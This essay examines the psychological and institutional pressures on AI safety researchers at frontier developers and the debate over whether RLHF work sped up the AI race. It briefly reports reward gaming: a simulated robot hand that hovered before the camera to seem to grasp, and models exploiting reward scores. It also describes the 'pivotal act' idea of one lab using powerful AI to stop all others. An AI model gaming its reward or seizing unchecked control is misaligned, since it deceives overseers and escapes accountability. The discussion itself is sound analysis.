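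The researcher could treat advice as Batson's participants treated the coin. She asks a wise friend whether to take the job, accepts if he says yes, and asks another friend if he says no. Afterwards she feels that she consulted widely. Nobody has tested whether people choose careers this way, and Batson's own results give a reason to doubt it. When the stakes were raised by adding mild electric shocks to the bad task, half of the participants took the good task and admitted that this wasn't morally right. Someone deciding about a large salary might likewise drop the pretence and say that she wants the money.

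### Nearly everyone feels more moral than average

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people how well traits related to morality, competence and sociability described themselves and the average person. A person can reasonably rate herself above average on a moral trait such as honesty, since she knows much more about her own good deeds than about a stranger's. Tappin and McKay therefore estimated how large a gap this difference in knowledge could justify, and counted only the rest as irrational. Almost everyone inflated their moral qualities beyond that point, and by more than they inflated their competence or sociability.

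Other research supports the general finding. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues reported in 2014 that inmates of an English prison rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the public, and as equally law-abiding.

None of this shows that the researcher is worse than she thinks, because she may really be unusually conscientious. It shows that her feeling of being so is poor evidence. Suppose that everyone in the better half of the population thinks they belong there, and that 90% of the worse half think so too. If all she knows is that she thinks she belongs in the better half, the chance that she is right is

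0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 53%

The same calculation applies to the leaders of two rival developers who each believe they are the more responsible one. This belief drives the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Dong and colleagues made some participants feel morally superior, either by asking them to recall a time when they had behaved better than someone else or by showing them a fake, flattering personality result. These participants were less likely to take the short task openly. In two of the three experiments, this was especially true of those who cared a lot about being moral. But they were just as likely as everyone else to cheat after choosing the coin or another randomiser. The effect on open behaviour was weak in the first experiment. If it is real, the researcher's sense of her own goodness would improve what she does in meetings more than what she does alone with an ambiguous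 test result. The finding may not apply to her, though, because the participants had felt superior for only a few minutes and she may have felt that way for ten years.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency to behave worse after having done, or been credited with, something good. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller started much of this research in 2001. In one experiment, some participants had the chance to hire an outstanding applicant who was black or female. They were then more willing than other participants to say that a different job suited a white person or a man, as if they had already proved they weren't prejudiced. In later experiments, people who had bought environmentally friendly products shared less money and stole more.

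*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), by Irene Blanken and colleagues, combined 91 studies and found that people with a good deed behind them behaved worse, on average, than people without one. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the second about 59% of the time. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals had left disappointing results unpublished.

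Kuper and Bott (2019) examined this problem in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* They first checked a later and larger data set and found that an effect of about 0.5 had been entered as more than 3. They then corrected for missing studies in two ways. One method compares precise studies with imprecise ones to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The other estimates how often null results go unpublished and adjusts for them. The two methods gave quite different estimates, and Kuper and Bott thought the lower one might be too low and the higher one too high.

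Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separated those in which somebody observed the participants from those in which nobody did. The table gives the effect sizes before and after correction. (Rotella and colleagues use g, which is almost the same as d.)

| Analysis | Before correction | After correction |
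|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott, all experiments | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Rotella and colleagues, participants observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues, participants unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 |

By one calculation, the results from observed participants are about nine times as likely if moral licensing exists as if it doesn't, while the results from unobserved participants favor its absence by about the same ratio. The experiments probably differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that varied only whether participants were watched. The pattern does fit the large replications, many of which took place online, where participants may feel that nobody is watching. Two sets of studies with 801 and 1,274 people found no licensing, and one with 3,134 people found an effect of only 0.15.

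Monin and Miller's hiring experiment has not held up. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated it in a preregistered study of 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero in the scenario about ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08) and reversed in the scenario about gender (−0.50 to −0.38), where people with the supposed credential showed less bias. Chambers (2024), in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, approved the replication and published a reviewer's untested explanation for why the result differed from the original. In 2001, participants may have felt that they were choosing a black or female applicant despite the applicant's race or sex, whereas today they may feel that they are choosing the applicant because of it, which would change what the first choice means.

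On this evidence, the researcher has little reason to fear that safety work will secretly make her feel entitled to behave badly, but more reason to watch how she uses her reputation. Colleagues may forgive a shortcut from someone known for safety work that they would question in somebody else, and she may come to count on it. This extrapolates from experiments in which the good deed took a few minutes. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists some findings that suggest careers may have the opposite effect. Easy and recent good deeds have tended to lead to worse behaviour, while those that required sacrifice or happened long ago have made people more consistent. She adds that psychologists don't understand this pattern well. If it is right, someone who gave up a fortune for her principles is unlikely to show moral licensing.

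People also try to make up for what they have done wrong. Ferguson (2024) combined 132 results from 14,443 people and found a modest tendency (effect size 0.27) to do more good after doing something bad. A researcher who feels uneasy about her employer might therefore give more to charity, which would help the charity but leave her work as harmful as before.

### Why intelligence does not protect

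Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can keep a belief they want only if they find reasons for it that would satisfy a neutral observer. A clever person should be better at finding such reasons. When David Perkins and colleagues asked people to argue about public questions, those with higher IQs produced more arguments for their own side but no more for the other side.

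Dan Kahan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in 2013, with 1,111 Americans. They showed some participants the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but people can miss this if they notice only that 223 is the largest number. Participants who were good with numbers got the answer right more often. Kahan and colleagues gave other participants the same figures as data about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. This time, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most.

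Recent work doesn't support many writers' conclusion that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2021 that people in experiments on motivated reasoning differ in what they already believe about the facts as well as in their politics. Someone who has read for years that gun bans fail has some reason to look harder for a mistake in a table showing that they work, whichever party she supports. When they separated the two influences in three studies, political identity still affected people's reasoning, but no more so for able people. Ability did make people rely more on their earlier beliefs. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large sample chosen to represent the American public and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

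There is better evidence for the more modest claim that intelligence doesn't protect people. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that people's tendency to favour their own side has very little to do with how intelligent they are. So the researcher can't treat her ability as a safeguard. She can probably think of ten good reasons to accept the job in one evening, but a long list is better evidence of her skill at finding reasons than of the job's merits. If she formed her earlier beliefs among people who admire the company, careful thought may only make her surer of them.

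Most of this research concerns politics or short exercises, so applying it to a choice of career is again partly guesswork. One study is closer to what would happen after she accepted. Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers randomly decide which side each team must defend. The debaters came to believe the factual claims that favoured their side and grew more confident in its case. The shift was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after they had heard the opposing arguments for an hour, and multiplying the reward for accuracy by ten didn't make them more accurate. A researcher who spends two years explaining her company's safety plans to officials gets far more practice at arguing for one side than the debaters did, but unlike them, she can refuse to make an argument she doesn't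 believe.

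## What power and moral conviction do to people

The debaters could change only an audience's opinion, but if the researcher does well at the company, she will eventually hire people, spend a large budget and help decide whether a model is ready for release. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. This often-quoted saying can mean several things, each with different implications for her.

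### Three explanations for corrupt leaders

Power may change people, so that an honest junior researcher becomes a less honest head of department. Or corruptible people may be keener to get power, in which case the head of department was never very honest. Or power may not change people's characters but give them more chances to do harm, with more people watching. A junior researcher who skips a check spoils one experiment, while a chief executive with the same habits can endanger millions of people, and the press will probably report it.

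All three explanations fit the fact that many powerful people behave badly. They differ in what one would see in more controlled conditions.

| Whose behaviour one looks at | If power changes people | If corruptible people seek power | If power only adds opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want power, before they get it | Ordinary | Already worse | Ordinary |
| People who get power by lot | Worse | No different | Worse where power lets them take more |
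| The same people, facing a temptation that everyone faces | Worse | No different | No different |

If only the second explanation were true, a researcher who had never wanted power could accept a promotion without worrying about her character.

### Experiments that give people power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) chose leaders at random from Swiss business students, which ruled out selection. Each leader divided money with one or three followers who had no say. Leaders could keep a default split, give up a little to make the shares equal, or take an antisocial option that earned them 5 points for every 6 their followers lost. Some leaders also had a very antisocial option, which tripled both the gain and the loss. In the first experiment, leaders with one follower and no very antisocial option had an estimated 39% chance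 of choosing antisocially. The estimate was 61% with three followers, 59% with the very antisocial option, and 78% with both.

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the antisocial option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Some gained two followers after the fifth decision and could choose a very antisocial option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire started out fairer, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was largest in leaders with high testosterone.

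Ordinary people with more power took more for themselves, but power may not have changed their morals. The extra option offered three times the usual gain, so a leader who had always been willing to harm followers for that much, but not for the usual gain, would have behaved well until the option appeared. Having more followers also reduced the harm to each one. With one follower, the antisocial option cut that person's pay from 70 points to 10. With three, it cut each one's pay from 70 to 50. The total loss was the same, but anyone who hates to leave a person with almost nothing would find it easier to take a little from each of three people.

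In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same game with 177 leaders and measured their moral reasoning. Leaders with three followers relied less on principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one. Leaders with the extra payout option behaved more selfishly, but changes in their moral reasoning did not explain this. These results suggest that having more followers affected how leaders reasoned, while the extra option mainly gave them more opportunity to act selfishly. The study also found some evidence that worse reasoning led to more selfish behaviour, but Giurge and colleagues call it only suggestive.

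Mead et al. (2018) also tested whether power changes people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told all 206 participants that they had earned the best leadership score, but made only half of them boss of a group task. Power raised people's scores on the entitled, exploitative side of narcissism, mainly among those with high testosterone. Participants couldn't earn money by giving entitled answers to the questionnaire, so opportunity can't easily explain this result. But the bosses had held power for only minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over years.

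In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues proposed that power makes people more selfish if being moral matters little to their sense of who they are, and less selfish if it matters a lot. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes their experiment with 102 students, who could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points gave a student a better chance in a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, there would be no lottery. Students who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however much they cared about being moral. Among those who had written about a time when they felt powerful, students who cared little about being moral took 7.5 points and those who cared a lot took about 5.5.

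The researcher would no doubt place herself in the last group, but so would most people, because they rate their own morals highly. Bendahan and colleagues' honest leaders did no better than others at resisting power. DeCelles and colleagues also relied on asking people to remember feeling powerful, a method that has done badly in later tests. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports that the large collaboration Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce a well-known finding that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, exercises of this kind didn't make participants feel more powerful. Lammers et al. suggest that the exercise depends on how easily people can recall having power, which differs between groups. That may be right, but it could also help explain away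 almost any failed test of the method.

*When those who know do share* reports three experiments that tested whether power makes people keep useful information from their group. The correlation was 0.24 in the first, 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helping, giving or cooperating. The effect depended on whether other people could see the act. In the 10 results where they could, the researchers found that power made people kinder by 0.75 standard deviations. In the 13 where they couldn't, it made people less kind by 0.37, though the uncertainty range just includes zero. Several uncertainty ranges in the paper's tables don't contain their own estimates, so the data may contain errors. If the pattern is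 real, a powerful person's public generosity is a poor guide to how she behaves in private.

Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, whereas status, meaning the respect of others, was associated with less. This correlation doesn't show whether power makes people behave less ethically or whether less ethical people are more likely to obtain it.

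Evidence on who seeks power is thinner and mixed. York University's YFile describes a role-playing study in which Chinese participants with a stronger need for power made more unethical decisions. In 2017 Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang reported that Indian students who appeared to cheat when reporting dice rolls were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues then found the opposite in Denmark, where the more honest students preferred public service. Danish officials have few chances to take bribes, so dishonest people do better in other jobs. Jobs seem to attract people who want what they offer. If so, frontier AI developers probably attract different people now that they can make their staff rich than when they were small and obscure.

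Of the three explanations, opportunity has the best experimental support. Power probably also changes some people, but the studies that measured this best are few and short. The researcher can't rely on her honesty to protect her, and she should expect the danger to rise when a promotion lets her make decisions that nobody else reviews.

### Gradual drift

A leader can go wrong gradually. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) ran four studies that gave people repeated chances to cheat. People ended up cheating more when the temptation grew step by step than when a large temptation arrived suddenly. Once they had excused a small breach, they needed only a slightly bigger excuse for the next one. The effect was weaker when the researchers put participants in a cautious frame of mind beforehand.

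Other people's small breaches are also easy to miss. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman showed in 2009 that people who checked someone else's estimates of the money in a jar were more likely to approve inflated figures if the inflation had grown gradually over many rounds. A safety reviewer who compares each model's test results only with those of the previous model could make the same mistake. If she allows each release to be 10% riskier than the last, the eighth release after the first can be more than twice as risky as the first without her ever approving a large increase.

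But people don't always drift. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, leaders whose power stayed the same barely changed over 15 rounds. Their estimated chance of choosing antisocially in all five rounds of a stage went from 14% to 13% to 15%, while for leaders who gained power it rose from 20% to 25% to 39%. Nils Köbis and colleagues even found in 2017 that people were more willing to commit serious bribery when the chance came suddenly than when smaller favours led up to it, perhaps because they had to justify themselves only once. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause drift, which is more likely when the temptation also grows, as it does at a company where each new model is worth more than the last.

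### Harm done for a cause

A corrupt leader in these experiments wants something for himself, but in *Evil: Inside Human Violence and Cruelty* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister described people who do harm because they believe it serves a good end. He called this kind of harm idealistic and distinguished it from harm done for gain, out of wounded pride, or, more rarely, for pleasure. A robber usually stops when he has the money, but an idealist may feel that it would be wrong to stop, so the conscience that restrains other wrongdoers can drive him on. He also has little reason to compromise with opponents he thinks are against the good itself. Baumeister drew mainly on history and perpetrators' own accounts, so his categories help describe cases but don't show how often idealists turn cruel.

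Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s may be an example of what power and moral conviction do to people, though they are usually cited as proof of blind obedience. A scientist told volunteers to give a stranger an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the shock by 15 volts each time. The stranger was acting and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the final switch, at 450 volts. Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible for what they do.

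Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers were engaged followers, who continued because they identified with the scientist and believed in his work. Part of their evidence comes from the phrases the scientist used on people who hesitated, the last and harshest of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on". When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment decades later, nobody who heard that phrase continued. But only people who had already resisted several times heard it, which might explain their refusal. So in 2014 Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney gave each participant just one of the phrases, in a milder task that involved insulting groups of people. The direct order worked worst, and an appeal to the needs of the experiment worked much better.

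Many of Milgram's volunteers may not have thought they were hurting anyone, which would weaken this reading. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his unpublished records and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews held straight after the experiment and found that people who had gone on to the end most often explained that the learner wasn't really being harmed. Belief in science may have made the scientist's assurances easier to trust, rather than making cruelty seem worthwhile.

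Either version is relevant to the researcher. If her manager ordered her to approve a model she thought dangerous, she would probably refuse. But if he told her that the mission depended on releasing it before a reckless rival released something worse, and that the safety team had the risk under control, she might approve it and feel she had done something difficult and right.

### When conviction becomes fanaticism

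Most people with strong convictions harm nobody. Some writers on long-term risk have recently tried to explain what makes the dangerous ones different. They use "ideological fanaticism" to mean refusing to revise one's beliefs, seeing the world as a struggle between good and evil, and thinking any means justified against the enemy. They worry that fanatics could keep or improve their technology while losing the ability to reflect on how to use it. To guard against this, they recommend liberal democratic principles such as the separation of powers, the rule of law and universal rights.

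Critics replied that confident people who think themselves reasonable can be as dangerous as zealots. One cited Indonesia, where anti-communist massacres killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966, with encouragement from the United States, which presented itself as the defender of freedom. Defenders of the idea blamed fanatical anti-communism and said American officials had to hide what they did because it violated their country's principles. Another critic objected that Marxists excuse communist atrocities in much the same way. The defenders thought the cases differed because Leninists abolish checks on power by design, while a free press and independent courts can eventually expose a liberal government's crimes.

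That answer works fairly well for secret operations but less well for what liberal governments have done openly. A critic mentioned that British imperial officials used liberal economic ideas to justify doing little about famines, and they didn't have to hide those ideas from Parliament.

The criticism matters for AI because few of the people shaping it look like zealots. They publish probabilities, invite objections and often change their minds about details. They can do all of this without ever questioning whether they are the right people to shape AI.

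### Founders who trust only themselves

Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic's staff of thinking that nobody else will act responsibly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey in which 17 AI safety experts named their field's biggest mistakes. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when those motivations lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, another researcher, suggested imagining that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, in which case an observer would suspect that something had gone wrong.

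Some people in AI safety have taken the reasoning further and discussed a "pivotal act", in which whoever first builds a controllable, very powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building one. An anonymous critic who claims to have worked at a frontier developer compares this to a character in Dostoevsky's *Demons* who starts from unlimited freedom and ends with unlimited despotism. The critic says that staff at rival companies each believe they are uniquely important, and that they tolerate great risks because handing control to less capable people seems worse. Readers doubted that the critic had ever been an insider, and one who knows the companies thought their staff's opinions were more varied than the critic suggested. But the objection to the pivotal act doesn't depend on who made it, because a plan meant to protect humanity would still put one organisation beyond anyone's control,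 which is also what a tyrant would want.

A founder's sincerity is poor protection against the corruption of good intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed that evolution shaped people to feel justified when they seize power. A better test is whether a founder who calls his company the most responsible will let other people check that claim and accept their answer. Amodei has asked for laws that would bind Anthropic and agreed to have independent evaluators inside the company, which suggests he doesn't trust only himself. Critics can fairly reply that he hasn't yet had to obey an evaluator who told him to stop.

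### Opponents who no longer weigh consequences

People who oppose AI can become just as certain. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), the psychologist Michael Inzlicht says her working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, shows that attitudes to AI have changed from preferences into judgements of good and evil, so that people hold strong opinions they sometimes refuse to examine. Inzlicht regards AI as a normal technology, which affects how he sees its critics, but someone who thinks AI might kill her children will naturally speak of it in moral terms.

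Psychologists often test whether people's opposition is absolute by asking if they would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small. In 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin asked Americans such a question about genetically modified food. They found that 64% opposed it, and that 71% of these opponents wanted it banned whatever the risks and benefits. Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2020 that many people who give that answer don't mean it literally, and that their opposition still depends on the harm they expect. Researchers who classified AI's opponents as absolutists based on one survey question could make the same error.

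Ignoring benefits isn't always a fault, either. Most people would oppose slavery however much it raised output, and we don't call them fanatics for it. An opponent of AI who thinks it wrong to risk people's lives without their consent is relying on the same kind of side constraint, a limit on what may be done whatever the benefits. She should still check her facts, because her principle wouldn't apply to a system that didn't endanger anyone. And if she takes consent and safety seriously, she can't ignore them when the person at risk is an AI executive, whereas a fanatic would think the cause removed such limits.

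### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. According to Transformer, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of human extinction from AI, and over two years had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Within two days, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the same house, and released them while the investigation continued.

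PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned it quickly. The approving comments came mostly from the wider public on Reddit and Instagram, where some users joked about the attack and one asked how to contribute to bail. Transformer compares these users with the admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024. Their approval may come more from anger at billionaires than from any theory about AI.

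Transformer points out that someone who believes superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. Even granting that belief, the reasoning is bad, because rivals would carry on if one executive died, the survivors would have a good excuse to work in greater secrecy, and legislators would find it harder to listen to peaceful campaigners. Someone who turns to violence without considering these effects has stopped weighing consequences, so his violence can't be attributed to weighing them.

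Critics of the movement say that its warnings make such attacks likely. The unilateralist's curse partly supports this. If 10,000 people believe the warnings and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning violent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, even though almost all of them are peaceful. One attack is therefore very weak evidence about the typical campaigner. Transformer notes that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence against oil executives that the critics' reasoning implies, and argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do.

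Campaigners' words can still raise or lower those odds. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the danger. Listeners couldn't have known that from the clips, and in a large enough audience somebody may take such a sentence literally.

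## Whether AI safety work advanced what it set out to prevent

The background to Daniel Filan's oil-company comparison is the history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People who feared advanced AI helped found all three, and safety researchers there developed methods that made AI products much more useful. Some critics, including a few who took part, think these founders and researchers helped start the race they had wanted to prevent.

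### What the founders said they were for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with the aim of "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve other problems. Richard Ngo, who tells much of this history in *What just happened?* (2026), writes that Legg had already given talks about the danger of AI. In a 2011 interview, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century. He later set up two teams at DeepMind. One worked on safety, and the other, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team", tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

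Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, did it first. That December, they and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole without having to make money. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that now controls the company, still says it exists to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity.

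Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. They described it as a safety and research company that would build reliable AI systems people could understand and steer. In 2023 Anthropic said it needed to work with the most capable models because some dangers might appear only in them. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

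OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic now gives the AI race as a reason for building frontier models. Ngo thinks it overlooks how much Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI contributed to that race.

### How human feedback works

The method at the centre of the dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model fresh from pre-training only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers use RLHF to change this in three steps:

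1. People look at pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty if it moves too far from the original.

If two answers have scores a and b, the reward model usually predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

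P = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so an answer with a score of 2 should beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The penalty in the third step matters because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of people's judgement. A language model that chases its score too hard finds answers that score well but that people dislike.

Safety researchers wanted AI to learn from human judgements because nobody knows how to write down what people value as a formula. In 2017, Paul Christiano at OpenAI, with Amodei, Legg and others, showed that a simulated figure could learn a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took a person less than an hour. But in another of their tests, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

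Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he hoped it would lead to methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. One such method is debate, proposed by his colleague Geoffrey Irving, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. These methods also require training on expensive human judgements, an approach that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical.

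### Its part in ChatGPT

OpenAI applied RLHF to language models, first in research and then in a product called InstructGPT. Another team, led by John Schulman, built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that WebGPT was an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety researchers joined it. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which combined WebGPT's question-and-answer format with InstructGPT's training. One researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever and set off a wave of investment in AI.

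People disagree about how much of that success came from RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano's essay that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect on AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. Anyone could talk to ChatGPT directly, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-3 mainly to software developers, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect.

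Ngo doubts this. He cites OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This comparison may overstate the benefit of RLHF, since Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, suggested that InstructGPT had learned to please the particular people who rated it. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the figure. Christiano made a closer comparison, between two later versions of GPT-3, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF, and thought they differed only modestly. Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users would have stayed away if the chatbot had been slightly worse.

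### Ngo's charge

Ngo witnessed these events and has a stake in how people judge them. He worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018, where he helped train simulated characters with human feedback, and joined OpenAI in 2021. He says he went there in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power. He now promotes a different kind of research, which may gain support if people lose faith in the work he criticises, and he agrees that his history should make readers more sceptical of him.

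His argument begins with many safety researchers' stated plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities. To follow it, a researcher has to guess what would happen without each project. Because many guesses are plausible, she can usually find one that favours the project she already wants to do.

Colleagues could have challenged her, but Ngo says the safety community, himself included, was too afraid of criticising powerful people and too willing to assume they meant well. When he reread a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found he had voted strongly against it, he thinks because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also faults Christiano for never publicly criticising OpenAI while working there. Ngo believes Christiano privately opposed the push to build much larger language models, but outsiders didn't know this and took his presence as a reason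 to trust the company's plans.

Without such challenges, people came to count building stronger models as alignment research. Amodei, who led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that when OpenAI's models wouldn't follow instructions, his group decided to "just make the language models stronger". Irving then moved to DeepMind, where senior scientists preferred games and simulated worlds, and persuaded the lab to take language models seriously. His team there used RLHF to build a chatbot called Sparrow and presented it as alignment work. Anthropic announced in its first paper that it would tackle alignment directly by training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic had to build the assistant it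 meant to align.

The claim that the boundary blurred has some independent support. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a researcher reported that his team had compared AI safety tests with tests of general ability and found that about half of the safety tests they examined mostly measured general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety by training a stronger model.

Each group also believed that somebody else would build these systems if it held back. But Ngo argues that this would most likely have been another safety researcher, since people concerned about safety were deeply involved in ChatGPT, Sparrow and the early version of Claude. If so, they made the same mistake as the ten reluctant chemists. The claim is a little too strong, because other groups were building chatbots too. Google announced LaMDA in 2021, and Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. Still, it isn't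 clear that either company would have set off the same race at the same time, since Google largely kept LaMDA to itself and few people used BlenderBot.

Ngo calls producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization." He says that people who tend to do this can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that don't hold them to account. He doesn't say that speeding up AI was bad for the world, which he thinks he can't judge reliably. He holds alignment researchers to a higher standard because he thinks they consider their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of their size.

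### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers defended faster progress directly, arguing that it helps avoid what they call an overhang. If computer chips keep improving while nobody learns how to use them well for AI, AI could improve very suddenly once somebody does, because the chips would already be there. If researchers used each improvement as it came, AI would advance earlier but more gradually, and people would have longer to study nearly dangerous systems and write laws.

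An example with invented figures shows when this works. An AI system's ability is the sum of its hardware points and its software points, and the system becomes nearly dangerous at 8 points and dangerous at 10. Hardware gains one point a year. Software also gains one point a year if people work on it steadily. If they hold back for four years, software then gains four points a year while they catch up.

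| What people do | Months until 8 points | Months from 8 to 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Work steadily on software | 48 | 12 |
| Hold back for four years, then catch up | 58 | 5 |
| Work steadily, and early success doubles the growth of hardware after two years | 40 | 8 |

Holding back gains about two months overall but cuts the time with nearly dangerous systems by more than half. That would be a bad trade if Christiano is right that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study such systems. On these figures, steady work is better if a month with those systems is worth more than about 1.3 earlier months.

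The third row illustrates Ngo's main objection, that early success also attracts money for more hardware. In this case, the dangerous system arrives more than a year sooner than if people had held back, and a month in the final stretch has to be worth about 5.5 earlier months to compensate. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also noticed that safety-minded people had defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would still limit progress, which would be false if they sped up everything.

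Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang. Later Ngo heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The conflict between the two plans doesn't by itself show that Altman never believed the argument, since he could have changed his mind as demand for chips grew.

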